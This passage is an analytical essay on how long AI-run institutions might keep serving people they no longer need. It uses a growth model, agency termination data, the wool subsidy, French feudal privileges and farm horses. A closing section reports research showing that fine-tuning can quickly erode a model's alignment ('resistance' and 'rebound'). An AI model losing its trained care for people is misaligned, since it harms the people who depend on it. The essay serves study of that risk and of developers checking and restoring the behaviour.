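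People can also defend the services they receive. Patients can vote, sue, protest or embarrass a minister, whereas a horse can only eat the fruit or leave it. Unlike a strike, a lawsuit can work even if the institution no longer needs the people who bring it, but only if the institution obeys court orders.

Plants and institutions differ most in how they change. Under the breeder's equation, fruit takes many generations to shrink, but the directors of an institution can end a service at a single meeting. Founders can also prolong a service by writing it into a constitution, setting aside money for it and requiring a large majority to change it, while a tree cannot protect its fruit from later selection.

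Nobody can convert the time a trait takes to decay in pansies or monkeyflowers into years for a ministry, but the factors that set the pace apply better to institutions. A burdensome service should disappear sooner than one that takes little effort, and sooner still where some organisations already manage without it.

### What competition alone would do

Suppose that no organisation ever decides to stop serving people, and that the only threat comes from rivals that never served them. Both groups would otherwise grow at the same rate, *g*, but service lowers an organisation's growth by *c* a year. After *t* years, the serving group has grown by a factor of e^((*g* − *c*)*t*) and the other group by e^(*gt*). Dividing one by the other removes *g*, so

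odds of serving to non-serving = starting odds × e^(−*ct*)

The odds compare the total sizes of the two groups. If they start at 99 to 1, the groups are equal once e^(*ct*) reaches 99, after ln 99/*c*, or about 4.6/*c*, years. That is about 230 years if service lowers growth by 2 per cent a year, and 23 years if it lowers growth by 20 per cent.

| Growth lost to service each year | Years for the serving share to fall from 99 to 90 per cent | From 99 to 50 per cent | From 99 to 1 per cent |
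|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 480 | 920 | 1,840 |
| 2 per cent | 120 | 230 | 460 |
| 5 per cent | 48 | 92 | 184 |
| 20 per cent | 12 | 23 | 46 |

The decline is hard to see at first. With a 2 per cent loss of growth, the serving share falls only from 99 to 98.5 per cent in the first 20 years, although the odds are already falling as fast as they ever will. If non-serving organisations started at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, they would be 10,000 times rarer, but parity would take only three times as long, about 690 years.

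The result depends mostly on *c*, which nobody has measured. We can roughly estimate it for an organisation that reinvests everything it doesn't give away. If the organisation gives people a tenth of its income, it loses a tenth of its growth. In an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year, *c* is then 0.3 per cent and parity takes about 1,500 years. If the economy grows by 20 per cent a year, *c* is 2 per cent. For *c* to reach 20 per cent, an organisation would have to give away, say, half its income in an economy growing by 40 per cent a year. But service could also slow growth in other ways, such as by requiring a person to approve every decision.

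The model's most doubtful assumption is that organisations never change their policy. Suppose instead that service doesn't slow growth, but that each year 2 per cent of the organisations still providing it decide to stop. Half would have stopped after about 34 years. Ordinary decisions could therefore end a service much sooner than competition would, even when competitive pressure is mild. The model also assumes that *c* stays constant and that serving people brings no benefit in return, such as loyal customers or public order.

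As the Price equation showed, competition cannot reduce service where an enforced law puts the same burden on every organisation, or where a monopoly has no rivals. In those cases the model cannot predict how long service would last. Whoever controlled a monopoly could continue its service for centuries or end it immediately.

Organisations might also adopt a shared standard of serving people and refuse to trade with any that abandoned it. Service would hold as long as this penalty exceeded *c*, but the penalty would shrink as fewer organisations upheld the standard. Suppose it lowers growth by 5 per cent a year when everyone upholds the standard, and by proportionally less as support falls. If *c* is 2 per cent, organisations that don't serve people lose ground while those that do make up more than 40 per cent of the economy, and gain ground below that share. With 99 per cent support at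 the start, the standard could last indefinitely, but it could collapse if a war or recession pushed support below 40 per cent.

### Agencies that end and work that continues

There are no historical AI-run institutions to compare with these figures, but many organisations and privileges have outlived their original purpose. All of them existed in societies that depended on human work. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the systems people now find abhorrent relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The historical cases therefore show how long an arrangement can last after one reason for it has gone, while other reasons to look after people remain.

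Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, examined the common view that government agencies rarely end. His sample covered 421 US federal agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, and only 27 had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, objected that this method misses every agency the government created and closed between those two dates. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be safer than independent ones.

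Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. His article gives this as 62 per cent, but the counts come to 59 per cent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His data cover 6,550 years of agency life, so about 3.8 per cent of agencies ended in an average year. If that rate were constant, half would be gone after 18 years.

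The rate is not constant. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians close an agency only after they have learned how it performs. They found that, contrary to what earlier writers had assumed, the risk of closure does not simply fall with age.

An agency's risk of being ended also depended heavily on who held power. The risk was 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It more than tripled when one party had created the agency while controlling both Congress and the White House, and the other party then took both. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order. Lewis did not measure whether the agencies were still useful, so his figures do not measure how long a useless one survives.

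They also exaggerate how quickly services disappear. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new board. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when its staff and some of its functions carried on elsewhere. Trees have no equivalent, because a fruit disappears with its species. For people who rely on a service, whether the work continues matters more than whether the agency does.

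### Wool for uniforms

During the Second World War and the Korean War, the United States imported half the wool for its military uniforms. Congress declared wool a strategic material, and in 1954 it began paying ranchers a bonus in proportion to their sales. The bonus also covered mohair, the hair of Angora goats, which never had any strategic value. The Pentagon took wool off its list of strategic materials in 1960, according to *End the Wool and Mohair Subsidy*, a recommendation by Vice President Al Gore's task force on government reform. The payments continued for another 35 years. They also failed to achieve their purpose, since wool production fell from 283 million pounds in 1955 to 89 million in 1988.

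Critics had pointed this out well before the subsidy ended. The Reagan administration tried and failed to remove it from a farm bill in 1985. *Wool and Mohair Program* (1990), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, recommended that Congress delete the references to national security because they no longer applied. Congress renewed the payments for five more years without considering what they were for.

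The subsidy survived because it mattered a great deal to a few people and little to anyone else. The top 1 per cent of producers received almost half the money. The chairman of the House agriculture committee came from Texas, the state that benefited most. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wool Subsidy's End Shows Vigor of Sacred Cows*, Congress ended the programme in 1993 because a new president from the majority party had singled it out, newspapers had taken up the story, and there was pressure to reduce the deficit. Apart from brief wartime subsidies, a historian at the Department of Agriculture could find only one earlier farm subsidy that Congress had ended completely.

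Wool and mohair payments resumed for the 1999 marketing year, and the 2002 farm bill restored regular support, according to *Wool and Mohair Price Support* (Canada, 2008). The support still exists, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025) has announced higher loan rates for the 2026 crop, including $5 a pound for mohair.

A repealed subsidy is evidently easier to restore than a broken gene, as long as the people who want it are still organised. But the revived subsidy is much smaller: Congress had authorised up to 190 million dollars a year before the repeal, and by 2008 wool and mohair together cost about 7 million. The revived subsidy is also part of a general loan scheme for farmers, so the inertia of a policy about uniforms explains little of its survival since 2002.

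### Lords who no longer governed

The French nobility kept its privileges for longer, and those privileges were a far heavier burden. In *Showing How Men Thus Similar Were More Divided Than Ever*, a chapter of his history of the old regime, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that the nobles probably began as the nation's leading men and only later became a closed caste. Medieval lords defended their districts, judged disputes and governed. In return they collected dues from the peasants and were exempt from the main direct tax. During the seventeenth century, royal officials called intendants took over much of local government, but the lords kept the dues and the exemption.

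In *Why Feudal Rights Had Become More Odious to the People in France*, Tocqueville explained that the French resented these rights more than people in countries where lords had greater power because many French peasants owned their land and still paid a lord who no longer did anything for them. The National Assembly voted to abolish the feudal system in August 1789, and by 1793 the last dues had been abolished without compensation. If the lords lost their duties between the 1630s and the 1660s, when the intendants became established, their privileges outlasted those duties by roughly 125 to 155 years. The dates are approximate because the duties faded gradually and at different times in different places.

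In *England compared to France*, the historian Hippolyte Taine contrasts French nobles with English lords, who still did public work in their parishes or in Parliament, where they could stop the king from spending too freely. He thought French nobles did no such work and used their remaining influence only for themselves. English lords kept their position long after 1789, which fits the idea that privilege is more secure when its holders do useful work. But England also had a different tax system and had already fought its civil war, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of usefulness.

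If AI-run institutions kept supporting people who contributed nothing, those people would be in the position of the French nobles. The precedent is less comforting than its length suggests, because inertia was only part of the reason the nobles' privileges lasted. The nobles also held army commissions, high offices and seats in the law courts, and they used these positions to block tax reform.

### Horses after the tractor

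In a passage that Erik Brynjolfsson quotes, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their place as the most important factor of production in the same way that horses had. Horses are a useful test case because they had no votes or property, so farmers could stop supporting them without their consent.

Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, put the number of horses and mules on American farms at 26.7 million in 1918 and below 3 million by 1960. A grown farm horse needed the crop from about three acres a year, and it had to eat whether or not it worked. Between 1880 and 1920, farm draught animals ate the crops from about 22 per cent of harvested cropland.

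The tractor's share of the pulling power on farms rose from 11 per cent in 1920 to 97 per cent in 1960. Fitting the competition model to these figures gives a *c* of nearly 14 per cent a year, enough to bring odds of 99 to 1 down to even in about 34 years. This rate mostly reflects farmers deciding to switch as tractors became cheaper and more versatile, rather than farms with tractors outgrowing the rest. It therefore supports the suspicion that decisions end an arrangement faster than competition does.

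In 1940 about four fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. Olmstead and Rhode explain the overlap by treating the tractor as a replacement for equipment that farmers already owned. A farmer with a healthy team could keep it for light work and not replace it. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959) reports that by 1956, two thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, so many farmers were feeding animals they hardly used.

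According to Csorba's other figures, about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940 went to slaughter for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. By 1956 it was almost half. Horses later became more common again, and a government survey counted 5.3 million in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation. Their owners feed them because they enjoy them. Institutions that had no use for people might likewise support them if whoever controlled those institutions valued people for their own sake, but this would be a new reason for service rather than a remnant of the old one.

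### Slow endings and sudden ones

The size of the burden explains some of the difference between these cases. Horses consumed more than a fifth of the harvest and were mostly gone within 40 years, whereas the wool subsidy was tiny for a federal program and lasted 35 years after losing its military purpose, until Congress repealed it. But the privileges of the French nobility were a heavy burden on the peasants and the treasury, and they lasted far longer than either.

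Who can make the decision also matters. Horses also had a lobby, the Horse Association of America, which blamed tractors for farm bankruptcies in the early 1920s but could not stop a farmer from buying one. Millions of farmers decided separately, so the change was steady and nobody could block it. The wool subsidy could end only by a vote of Congress, where a few well-placed members protected it for decades. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate* (2012) examines four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Three closed, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to its strong network of supporters.

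If AI-run institutions follow the same pattern, services that competing firms provide by choice would fade as farm horses did, at a pace that depends on how much they cost. Services that a state guarantees by law would last longer but could end abruptly. The French Assembly dismantled much of a centuries-old system in one summer, and Congress ended the wool payments within a year of the new president's first budget. People could therefore infer little from decades of stable service under a legal guarantee about how much longer it would last.

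Defenders also need power of their own. Legislators listened to wool producers presumably because they wanted votes and support from sheep-raising districts. Ordinary people far outnumber wool producers, but if votes no longer affected what the state did, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, their numbers would not help them much.

The best-known cases probably overstate how long arrangements usually outlast their use. Historians write about privileges that survived absurdly long, and seldom about arrangements that people dropped as soon as they stopped being useful. Kaufman's sample had a similar bias, and when Lewis corrected for it, agencies turned out to be much less durable than most observers had thought.

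### Trained behaviour in AI models

An AI-run institution could also stop serving people because its AI systems had changed, even if its rules had not. Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text (pretraining), then on a much smaller set of examples to make it helpful and safe (alignment). Organisations that use the model may train it further on their own tasks (fine-tuning). The helpful behaviour might not survive this later training if the training doesn't reward it.

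An AI model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it runs, and copies of them are exact. A model that nobody retrains therefore has no equivalent of the mutations that damage an unused gene. Its trained behaviour can last as long as someone keeps running it, although what it does will still vary with its instructions.

Further training can undo the behaviour quickly. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues (2024) saved versions of a model at successive stages of training, each with matching data. They then trained earlier versions forward on later data and later versions back on earlier data. In every model and dataset they tried, going back produced a smaller training error than going forward, which means the model fitted the old pattern more easily than the new one. They call this resistance. They also describe a related effect, rebound,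 in which a model trained against its alignment quickly returns towards its pretraining behaviour.

They explain that each body of training data influences the model roughly in proportion to its size, and the pretraining text is vastly larger than the alignment data. Pretraining's influence should therefore weaken if developers put a larger share of the total training into alignment. But more alignment training does not necessarily help. Models that had received more of it behaved better at first but deteriorated faster once further training worked against it, whereas one might expect long-established habits in people or institutions to be harder to undo.

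Training a model against its alignment resembles reversed selection, in which a trait has become harmful. An institution that had only stopped needing people would be closer to relaxed selection, because it would train its systems on efficiency or accuracy, not on treating anyone badly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that the damage further training does to alignment comes disproportionately from examples whose answers differ sharply from what the aligned model would have predicted. If so, a company that wanted to preserve alignment could slow the decay by choosing its training examples carefully.

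None of this work measured whether a model kept serving people whom its operator no longer needed. The experiments tested narrower behaviour, such as whether answers were safe or positive, and those by Ji and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier. A model that rebounds moves back towards patterns in its pretraining text, which contains examples of both kindness and neglect, so it does not necessarily become hostile or indifferent to people.

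Developers can test a model after each round of training and restore any behaviour it has lost, much as a grower replants the trees with the best fruit. The behaviour then depends on someone continuing to check. Checking matters most when an organisation replaces a model altogether, because the new model will have the old behaviour only if its developers train it to.
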